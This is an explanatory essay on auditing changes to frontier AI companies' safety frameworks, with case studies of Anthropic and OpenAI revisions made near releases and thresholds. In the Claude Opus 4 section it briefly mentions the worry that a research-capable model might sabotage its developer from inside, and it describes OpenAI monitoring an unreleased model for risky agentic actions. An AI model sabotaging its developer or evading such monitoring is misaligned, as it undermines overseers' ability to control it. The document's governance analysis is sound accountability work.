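# How outsiders can audit changes to frontier AI safety frameworks

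## What safety frameworks promise and who can change them

A safety framework is a document that sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models, such as help with building biological weapons. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The first framework appeared in September 2023 as a voluntary promise. California law now requires large developers to publish one.

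Developers often revise their frameworks, sometimes because they have found a flaw in a promise and sometimes because keeping it has become burdensome. The new wording and the announcement may be the same in either case. Outsiders then have to judge from documents whether the company corrected a mistake or gave up a promise.

### The parts of a framework

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve frameworks. Most start from capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Companies run evaluations to see how close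 a model is to a threshold. A model that reaches one must have safeguards. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere, and others restrict what users can get a released model to do. If the safeguards are not ready, the usual consequence is that the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve include provisions for their own revision. Each company has therefore told the public to expect changes, and a revision alone is not a sign of bad faith.

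Threshold, safeguard and consequence together make an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before it goes further. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Its trigger is the result or event that makes it binding.

OpenAI publicly carried out one such commitment in August 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three areas, including cybersecurity. A model that reaches the High level in an area needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical, the next level, also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if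 it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes the company's response to tests of an unreleased model called Astra in early August. Over a few days, the tests showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from the tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability. Because of that conclusion, it moved to isolated testing environments, restricted network access, strengthened the protection of the weights and monitored Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent. It also paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

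OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but had not shown that the model was. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, says the company has treated models as over a threshold in such circumstances "out of an abundance of caution", but does not promise that it will do so again.

A small edit, sometimes of only two or three words, could weaken this commitment in several ways. OpenAI could exempt models it uses only in-house, demand positive proof of Critical ability before the rule applies, or hand the decision to a different official. It could also change "require" to "aim for", keep the finding private, or replace the pause with extra monitoring. Each would be a material change, meaning a change to a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

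Other triggers leave even more to judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a threshold for the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. The baseline is the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

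Gains in AI multiply from year to year, so doubling the pace means squaring the yearly gain. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the pace would bring a gain of about 81-fold. No single test measures this combined gain. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubled pace, so a forecast can be enough to cross the threshold.

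### Who has a framework and how often it changes

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with published frameworks had more than doubled during 2025. The older frameworks had gone through several editions by then. Google DeepMind was on version 3.0, and OpenAI had issued its second version sixteen months after its first.

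Anthropic has the longest history, and it shows how uneven revisions can be.

| Version | In force from | Main changes, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More general rules for testing and safeguards; new threshold for AI that advances AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
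| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Wider exclusion of insiders from the threats that one security standard must withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; explicit freedom to pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers over external review for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
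| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; new rules on who sees unredacted risk reports and on disclosing redactions |

Five of the eight revisions took effect during a four-and-a-half-month period in 2026. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026).

Version numbers are at best a rough guide to a change's importance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) amended a footnote, but the footnote determined which would-be thieves the company's security had to stop. Version 3.0 replaced the whole document, including its opening pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

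The AI research threshold has needed the most revision. Anthropic added it in version 2.0, split it in 2.1, and reworded it in 3.1 and 3.4. The company concedes in the 3.4 changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Who may amend a framework

Anthropic's rule on amendments is in the governance chapter of version 3.4 of its safety framework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board of directors approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

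The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and decides how to interpret the policy. It makes sense for this person to propose changes, because they know best where the text fails in practice. This also means that the board hears the case for loosening a commitment from the people who have to comply with it.

The trust has less say over amendments than over some other matters. Since version 3.2, it has had the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the assessments of its models that the company publishes every three to six months. But the board only has to consult the trust on changes to the policy itself, and could adopt a change that the trustees disliked. The clause also doesn't require Anthropic to give reasons, so a list of differences would satisfy it, although the company usually gives a fuller explanation.

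Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review doesn't assess substantive outcomes, so it could confirm that the board approved an amendment without examining whether the board had a good reason.

OpenAI sets out its commitments in two documents. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that document includes a chapter on how the company approves updates. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach, also covers internal practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI says it will continue to develop it. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a particular harm could come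 about. OpenAI sets its capability thresholds to match these models. A staff group therefore approves the reasoning behind OpenAI's thresholds, whereas under Anthropic's clause every change of wording goes to the board. Anyone examining a change at OpenAI also has to read both documents, because the company could alter a practice in one but not the other.

### What it means to audit a change

When a company changes its framework, outsiders can read the old text, the new text and the revision account, which is whatever the company publishes about what changed and why. The company keeps its drafts, board papers and rejected options private.

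Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework shows how much outsiders can learn from public material. It extended the interval between full rounds of evaluations from three months to six. In the changelog, Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of more thorough testing and better methods. In an October 2024 entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that its most recent evaluations had finished three days late.

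Anthropic could have lengthened the interval because it had found that rushed tests were poor tests, or because it had just missed a deadline and did not want to miss another. It deserves some credit for voluntarily disclosing the missed deadline, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering. But outsiders cannot tell from either text whether anyone at the company had argued for a longer interval before then. An internal memo from early 2024 making that argument would be strong evidence for the first explanation, provided an outsider could verify its date.

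Auditing a change here means examining it from outside after the company has made it, and judging how well the evidence supports the company's explanation against the alternatives. The auditor starts with the two texts and the dates they took effect, and looks for every material change and its direction. The auditor then checks those changes against the revision account, since companies sometimes leave changes out. The last and hardest step is working out why the company made the changes. The useful evidence for this is whatever the auditor can date: an earlier promise to revisit a rule, a test result, a release schedule, or an internal paper that the company agrees to disclose.

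Unlike an audit of framework changes, a compliance audit tests whether a company followed its framework as written, so a company can pass by amending a rule the day before it would have broken it.

Outsiders can learn a lot by comparing dated documents. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared that filing with the versions of 26 October and 2 November. On 2 November, Anthropic added an admission that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. On 10 November, it dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

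The comparison could not cover the reasons for the decision. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and it has not published some of its forecasts. METR had read a private version of the company's August 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. By METR's calculation, the figures in the private report implied 1.97, which is consistent with the public statement but much closer to 2 than a reader of the public report would guess.

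## What separates a planned revision from capitulation

An auditor can consider four main explanations for why a company changed a commitment. In a planned revision, the company makes the change at a time, or under conditions, that it set in advance. It might have promised a review every January, or a new test once an outside laboratory has validated one. In an unplanned change from new evidence, the company responds to something it learned but had not planned for, such as a study showing that a required test misses the danger.

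A clarification or correction makes the wording match what the company already meant. Suppose a rule covers "models released in the United States" only because someone copied the phrase from another policy, and the company has always applied the rule worldwide. Deleting "in the United States" corrects the text without changing the company's conduct.

A company capitulates when it loosens a commitment because keeping it has become burdensome, rather than because it has found the commitment mistaken.

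"Clarification" is the easiest of these labels to misuse. When Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework, it said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks in *Silent Revision* and found that this revision removed the number from the threshold for AI research, replacing acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" with acceleration from "historical rates". An outsider could have checked a model against the old figure.

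### Three separate questions

A planned revision can also be a capitulation, because capitulation depends on what caused the revision, not on when the company settled on it. For example, suppose a company expects next summer's model to reach a threshold that would require six months of security work. In January it announces a framework review for June, and its managers already intend to use the review to drop the requirement.

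| Why the company made the change | It had fixed a time or conditions | It had fixed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It found the commitment mistaken | It drops an unreliable test at a scheduled review | It amends the test within weeks of a surprising result |
| Keeping the commitment had become costly | It schedules a review just before a release and uses it to drop a rule that would cause delay | It drops the rule days before the rule would bind |

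People arguing about a revision often conflate three questions: whether the company foresaw the change, what caused it, and whether the new text is better. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) suggest that changelogs with reasons could help outsiders distinguish learning, strategic adaptation and weakening. But these categories can overlap, because learning is a cause of a change while weakening is an effect on the text, so a company can weaken a commitment because of what it has learned.

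Outsiders can partly tell from public evidence whether a company foresaw a revision. Earlier versions of the framework and dated announcements show whether the company had publicly set a date or condition for the change, but not what its managers privately expected.

Outsiders can also judge much of the new text without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing it with the old text and with published research. Williams and Freund judged Anthropic's version 3.0 largely in this way. However, such a comparison doesn't establish how safe the company is, because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or do the reverse.

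Public evidence can only make one explanation for a revision more or less probable. Auditors can ask whether the company would have made the same change if keeping the commitment had been no burden. If it would have, the burden was not the reason for the change.

A company may discover that a security rule costs ten times what it had estimated and conclude that the money would do more good elsewhere. Changing the rule for that reason is a borderline case, but it counts as capitulation because the rule still does what it was meant to do and only its cost has changed. "Capitulation" here refers only to the reason for the change. Whether the saving was worth the lost protection is part of evaluating the new text.

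### Why sincere promises give way

A company can capitulate without ever acting in bad faith. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, a paper on economic policy, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that the best plan to announce may not be the best plan to carry out later, even if the planner's aims never change. Economists call this time inconsistency.

One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. If people were sure the government would never build levees, they would stay away. But once houses are there, protecting them is worth the expense. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the levees.

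The mathematics comes down to one missing term. Let x₁ be what people do in the first period, π₂ the government's policy in the second, and S the welfare of society. A government that chooses π₂ in advance takes into account that people will adjust to it. That consideration adds a term to its calculation:

(change in x₁ caused by π₂) × (change in S caused by x₁)

A government that waits until the second period to choose leaves the term out, because x₁ is already settled. The two choices agree only if one of the term's factors is zero.

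Safety commitments fit this pattern. When a company publishes one, researchers may join because of it, regulators may decide to wait, and rivals may publish commitments of their own. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the company has already had those benefits, and keeping the commitment mostly means accepting a delay. Managers who made the promise sincerely can then conclude that dropping it is best, even if they have learned nothing new about the danger. Kydland and Prescott likewise argue against discretion without assuming that policymakers "are stupid or evil". *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes the same temptation among AI developers, who would all like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of following through.

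An auditor can therefore ask what the company learned between making the commitment and changing it. If the only change is that the commitment has started to constrain the company, capitulation is the better explanation.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in his work on bargaining that a party can gain by visibly giving up its freedom to retreat. A company that can amend its framework whenever its board agrees has given up little of that freedom. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were simple enough to make any deviation obvious and that were slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after a two-year delay.

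### Putting numbers on the evidence

Public evidence can only shift the probability that a company capitulated, so it helps to write down the size of each shift. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the company capitulated, divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. Multiplying the prior odds of capitulation by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

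All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an auditor starts at even odds between capitulation and every other explanation.

| Evidence | Probability under capitulation | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Odds of capitulation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 |
| The company loosened the commitment days before its trigger | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 to 1 |
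| It had announced the revision date a year earlier | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.75 to 1 |

The timing alone raises the probability of capitulation from 50% to about 86%. The early announcement lowers it to about 43%. The 0.05 figure is low but not zero because a company can schedule a capitulation, as with the June review.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, which is probably false here. A company that fixed its revision date a year ago could not have chosen it knowing when the trigger would arrive. It could still have timed its tests or release around that date, but much of the closeness between the revision and the trigger would be coincidence. Suppose that, among companies with a date fixed in advance, the probability of loosening days before the trigger is 0.2 under capitulation and 0.1 otherwise. The ratio for timing then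 falls from 6 to 2, and the final odds become 0.25 to 1.

The ratio for the announced date is just as sensitive to assumptions. Zhu notes that the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. Where annual reviews are routine, a company about to capitulate will have one scheduled too, so the ratio for the date is close to 1 and the odds stay near 6 to 1.

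Different reasonable assumptions can therefore lead to quite different conclusions from the same two facts. If an auditor publishes the assumed probabilities, readers can see which one they dispute.

### Why good reasons prove little

Companies explain most revisions, often carefully. Signalling theory, the branch of economics that studies how people reveal what others can't observe, implies that these explanations deserve little weight on their own.

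*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who can't tell able applicants from less able ones. Able people produce 2 units of value and less able people produce 1. Getting y units of education costs a less able person y and an able person y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able person then skips education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, and an able person gets it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. Education then separates the two groups perfectly, even though it doesn't make them more productive in this model.

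If a diploma were equally hard for more and less productive workers to get, both groups would make the same choice about education, and employers couldn't use the diploma to tell them apart. Similarly, evidence can favour one explanation of a revision, planning or capitulation, only if a company would find that evidence harder, or less worthwhile, to produce under the other.

Polished reasons fail this test because a company that gave in can write a persuasive post as well as one that learned something. If the probability of such a post is 0.9 under capitulation and 0.95 otherwise, seeing one lowers the odds of capitulation in the example from 0.75:1 to about 0.71:1.

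A statement that anyone could make without penalty can still sometimes be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who wants to give her a suitable job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. Companies that revise their frameworks are usually in the second position, because they would like the public to think that they learned something, whatever the real cause of the revision.

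An admission against interest is more informative. If a company writes that it dropped a rule because the rule would have delayed a product, an auditor should take that seriously, since a company with a better reason would have little cause to invent this one. Reasons are also more credible when they include facts that outsiders can check, such as the results of a published study, because a company without such results would have to fabricate them and risk exposure.

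The framework is also a signal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists public commitments to test AI models as an example of "tying hands", which costs the sender something only if it breaks its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested tying hands experimentally alongside upfront costs, costs incurred in instalments, and upfront costs that the sender can later reduce. All four mechanisms could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Quek studied signals in international relations, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a promise will persuade few people if the company can amend it with little penalty.

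### Marks that can move the odds

Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can manipulate, from indices, which they can't. Once a company has published a framework and others have saved copies, the company can no longer change the old text or its date, so these are close to being indices, while the announcement of a revision is a signal. An auditor should generally put more trust in evidence the company can no longer alter.

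The most obvious sign of capitulation is a loosening close to the trigger. Stelling and colleagues note that unexplained changes are especially hard to interpret when they fall near high-stakes deployment decisions. But companies learn most about a rule when they are about to apply it, so honest corrections also cluster near the trigger. If that raises the probability of a late loosening under the other explanations from 0.1 to 0.3, the likelihood ratio for capitulation drops from 6 to 2. An early loosening doesn't rule out capitulation either, because managers who know that outsiders check the timing can act early.

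The more that revision rules specify in advance, the stronger the evidence that a change made under them was planned. Setting only a review date leaves the outcome open, while a rule that names both the finding that would prompt a change and the replacement that would follow leaves a developer little room to give in to pressure. Researchers do something similar when they specify adaptations to a clinical trial before it begins.

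A pure tightening can't be a capitulation, but a loosening is only weak evidence of one because loosenings are so common. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across seven companies and found that 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a less binding place. Language models helped classify the changes, and no second person independently checked the results. If a tenth of all such changes were capitulations, about 72% of the others would still be loosenings, so learning that a change was a loosening would multiply the odds of capitulation by only about 1.4.

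An equivalent replacement is better evidence that a revision was not capitulation. A company that found a rule mistaken should still want protection from the same danger and will usually replace the rule, while a company escaping a burden will want a weaker replacement. The auditor should check whether the new measure has the same trigger and constrains the company as much. Williams and Freund count the Risk Reports and published safety goals in Anthropic's version 3.0 as compensation for the dropped pause commitment. These measures give outsiders more information about the risks, but they don't stop the work as a pause would have.

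The auditor can also compare the reasons for a change with those the company gave for the original commitment. Holden Karnofsky, the lead developer of Anthropic's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal" of such policies. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can promise to pause without hoping that it will have to. A direct contradiction would be stronger evidence of capitulation. For example, a company that once defended a rule because rivals might be reckless can't easily cite reckless rivals as its reason for dropping it.

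### Three hard cases

Invented cases are useful for testing these definitions, because the facts are known.

Suppose a company's framework requires it to protect its model weights against state-backed thieves, unless a rival has released an equally capable model without such protection. A rival does so, and the company relaxes its security. The company has loosened its practice without changing its framework, so none of the four explanations applies.

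Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, analyse a famous escape clause of this type. Before 1914, major countries promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed price. They could suspend the promise during a war, on the understanding that they would restore the old price after the war and a period of adjustment. Bordo and Kydland treat such a suspension as part of the rule. A government broke the rule if it delayed restoring the old price beyond that period, and they count any purposeful deviation "under whatever guise" as discretion.

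By the same reasoning, the company keeps its word if the rival's security is in fact weak and the company restores its own protections once the rival's security is no longer weak. But outsiders would struggle to establish how well a rival guards its weights, which is much harder to observe than a war.

The auditor should also check how the clause has changed over time. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's first framework allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A company may use such a clause exactly as written but have widened it a year earlier, in which case the auditor should examine the widening.

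In another case, a company replaces "we test every model every six months" with "we test every publicly released model every three months". The announcement mentions the shorter interval. But the new rule no longer requires any tests of the company's most capable model, which it uses only in-house. The shorter interval adds little burden for the company because it applies only to weaker models.

Judging each dimension of the revision separately shows that the company has increased the frequency and narrowed the scope. An auditor who gave the revision a single overall grade might call it an improvement, but the narrowing needs its own explanation. Zhu codes any change that moves in both directions as a weakening, so that a gain can't cancel a loss. Excluding these mixed changes lowers the share of weakenings from 75% to 70%.

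Finally, suppose a company requires its models to take a written quiz on dangerous biology before each release. Researchers show publicly that models can pass or fail it for reasons unrelated to the danger. The company ignores the finding for a year, then cites it when dropping the quiz in the week the quiz would have delayed a launch.

The new text is better, and an outsider can conclude this with some confidence from the published research. But the company still capitulated, because it acted only when the rule became inconvenient. The main evidence is its year of inaction, which would be weaker evidence if the company could show that it had spent the year looking for a replacement. The auditor should report both findings, because the quality of the new text affects the safety of the next release, and the reason for the change helps predict what the company will do when a sound commitment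 becomes just as inconvenient.

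## Revisions made close to a release or a threshold

Critics often notice the timing of a change first. Three revisions at Anthropic and OpenAI drew suspicion because of their timing, but outsiders can learn more from the dates in some of these cases than in others.

### Insiders and the release of Claude Opus 4

Eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy, which shortened the list of types of attackers it had to prevent from stealing a model's weights. The list was part of the security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Each level was then a package of safeguards, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the ASL-3 package.

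The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government or under its pressure. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, along with a group Anthropic called sophisticated insiders. It defined this second group by access rather than skill, as employees who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic still promised robust controls against the rest of its staff.

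In the changelog, Anthropic defended the exclusion by considering the two dangers that called for ASL-3 security. The first is a model that helps people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic reasoned that the catastrophe would come from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards generally, than through theft. It concluded that the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. The second danger is a model that can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry there was that the model itself might sabotage the company from inside, which doesn't require theft.

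Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed both arguments the day after the release. He argued that thieves might want the model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that it could then spread widely. A model that does research could also speed up the work of a less careful developer that got hold of it. His most practical objection was that a company that can't stop an employee from stealing the model may also fail to stop an outsider who is using that employee's access. Organised criminals commonly get in this way, by hacking an employee, and Anthropic still promised protection against them under the standard. Anthropic had also not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights, so nobody outside could tell whether the exclusion covered a handful of staff or most of the engineers.

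Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Anthropic had been out of compliance before it changed the rule, and asked why else it would have changed the standard when it did. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the protections it had ready then met the new standard but not the old one, it was violating its policy until 14 May.

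He didn't claim to know that this had happened, and he listed ways Anthropic could have complied throughout. It might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. Or a late security assessment might have exposed a gap, which Anthropic then covered until the revision. Less flatteringly, Anthropic might have put off its decision about the model until after the revision, in the last eight days before launch.

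The policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim protections that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. They had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the clause doesn't mention the public. Anthropic did not list this clause among the changes in version 2.2, so it presumably applied before 14 May as well.

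In the changelog, Anthropic responds to Greenblatt's criticism of the exclusion itself but not of its timing. Anthropic had defined both dangers by 31 March 2025, and it cites no test, incident or study from the next six weeks. That counts somewhat against the idea that it had learned something new, but a team may not discover that its definitions don't work until it prepares to apply a standard. Greenblatt didn't have the three dates that would settle most of the dispute: when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, when it approved the safeguards, and when someone first proposed the exclusion.

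Anthropic had dropped another promise 52 days before the same release. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and in version 2.1 it withdrew a commitment to prepare the next level's evaluations in advance, saying that this would add needless complexity. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, asked the company what a commitment means if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has a defined process for updates, involving the board and the trust. An outsider can learn from this reply who approved the change, but not why they approved it that spring.

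### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has two tests: whether AI progress has doubled in pace, and whether models could replace the company's research staff. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy changed the wording of the first test three months after *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), but kept the second test the same.

| | Version 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
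|---|---|---|
| Progress must be at least twice | the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | that expected pace, and also the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations |
| If the trend continues, even greater acceleration | "could" follow | "seems likely" to follow |

Any situation that meets the July wording also meets the April wording, but some situations meet only the April wording. The April wording could therefore have become binding sooner than the July wording, but not later.

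The April and July versions of the test give different results when progress without AI is slowing down. Suppose the fastest past pace without AI was 1, and Anthropic estimates that the current pace is 1.7 but would be 0.8 without AI. Progress is then about 2.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, which meets the April test, but only 1.7 times the fastest past pace without AI, which does not meet the July test.

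Anthropic acknowledged this effect. It called the April changes "mostly clarificatory" but said some were substantive. In the July changelog, it described the case that the new wording excludes, in which overall progress is steady or slowing but much faster than it would be without AI. It argued that AI might then only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, so the trend could well continue without accelerating. The threshold is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, which speeds it up further. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a separate section on the new threshold.

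This reasoning is coherent, but it leaves out one of the threshold's dangers. In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic warns that AI systems at this level might do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments. A company would depend on its models just as heavily if they were sustaining a pace of progress that would otherwise slow.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz called the new wording "harder to parse but fine". He was more worried about the habit of changing thresholds, and expects Anthropic and its rivals to modify or otherwise get around one whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would allow more lenient rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when the company is responding to a pending event.

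The pending event came in the autumn. The main dates are these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Version 3.4 takes effect |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the August Risk Report; METR later finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by this day |
| 2 November | Anthropic says in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that this model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
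| 10 November | Anthropic says in a second amendment that it has met the threshold |
| 2 December | Version 3.4 is still the current policy |

News reports then said the company had activated part of its policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, places the news on the eve of Anthropic's stock market flotation. According to the filing that Zinner quotes, Anthropic based its decision on forecasts and its overall rate of progress, not on current models, so it must have relied on the acceleration test. The system card can still be right about Mythos 5.2, because it concerns only that model.

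Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans under version 3.4 to log and monitor all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results with outside review. It does not have to stop work. Version 2.2 had set a firmer requirement for "dramatic acceleration", which was security able to keep state-level attackers from stealing the weights, but the version 3.0 rewrite removed it. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. According to *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, the company had also warned investors on 2 November that it might rewrite the policy.

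Whether Anthropic would have met the April test sooner depends on two baselines it has not published. If METR's estimate of a 1.97-fold acceleration compares current progress with the fastest past pace, the April test would have been met once the expected pace without AI was 1.5% below that record, because 1.97 divided by 0.985 is 2. In the passages Zinner quotes, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going. This suggests that progress without AI would have slipped below its recent best. But if METR's 1.97 already uses the expected pace as its baseline, Anthropic was just short of both tests.

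An earlier crossing could have led to a full external review, which Version 3.1 required for any Risk Report that was significantly redacted and covered a model over the threshold. METR reviewed only the August report's section on automated research.

Even reviewers with extensive access could not determine a date. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative.

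The gap between the July revision and its trigger was seven days if an auditor uses the date that METR finds plausible, or 125 days if they use the date of Anthropic's announcement. Outsiders can establish that the revision made the threshold harder to meet and that Anthropic disclosed the change, but not that anyone at the company knew in July how close the old threshold was.

The flotation doesn't establish the company's motive either. Admitting that it had reached a safety threshold might alarm investors, but they would also learn that the company's AI is speeding up its research, which they may like.

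### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added a provision for loosening its safeguard requirements before it had any occasion to use it. Under the first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI could deploy a model only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. The second version, published on 15 April 2025, lets the company lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards.

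To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival's release has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

OpenAI's reason was that a dangerous system on the open market raises the risk to everyone and limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. If anyone can get help with a pathogen from a rival's model, OpenAI achieves less by refusing to provide it. Critics feared a race to the bottom. The last condition is supposed to prevent one, but it only requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards stood at 8 on an invented ten-point scale and the rival's at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still satisfy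 it.

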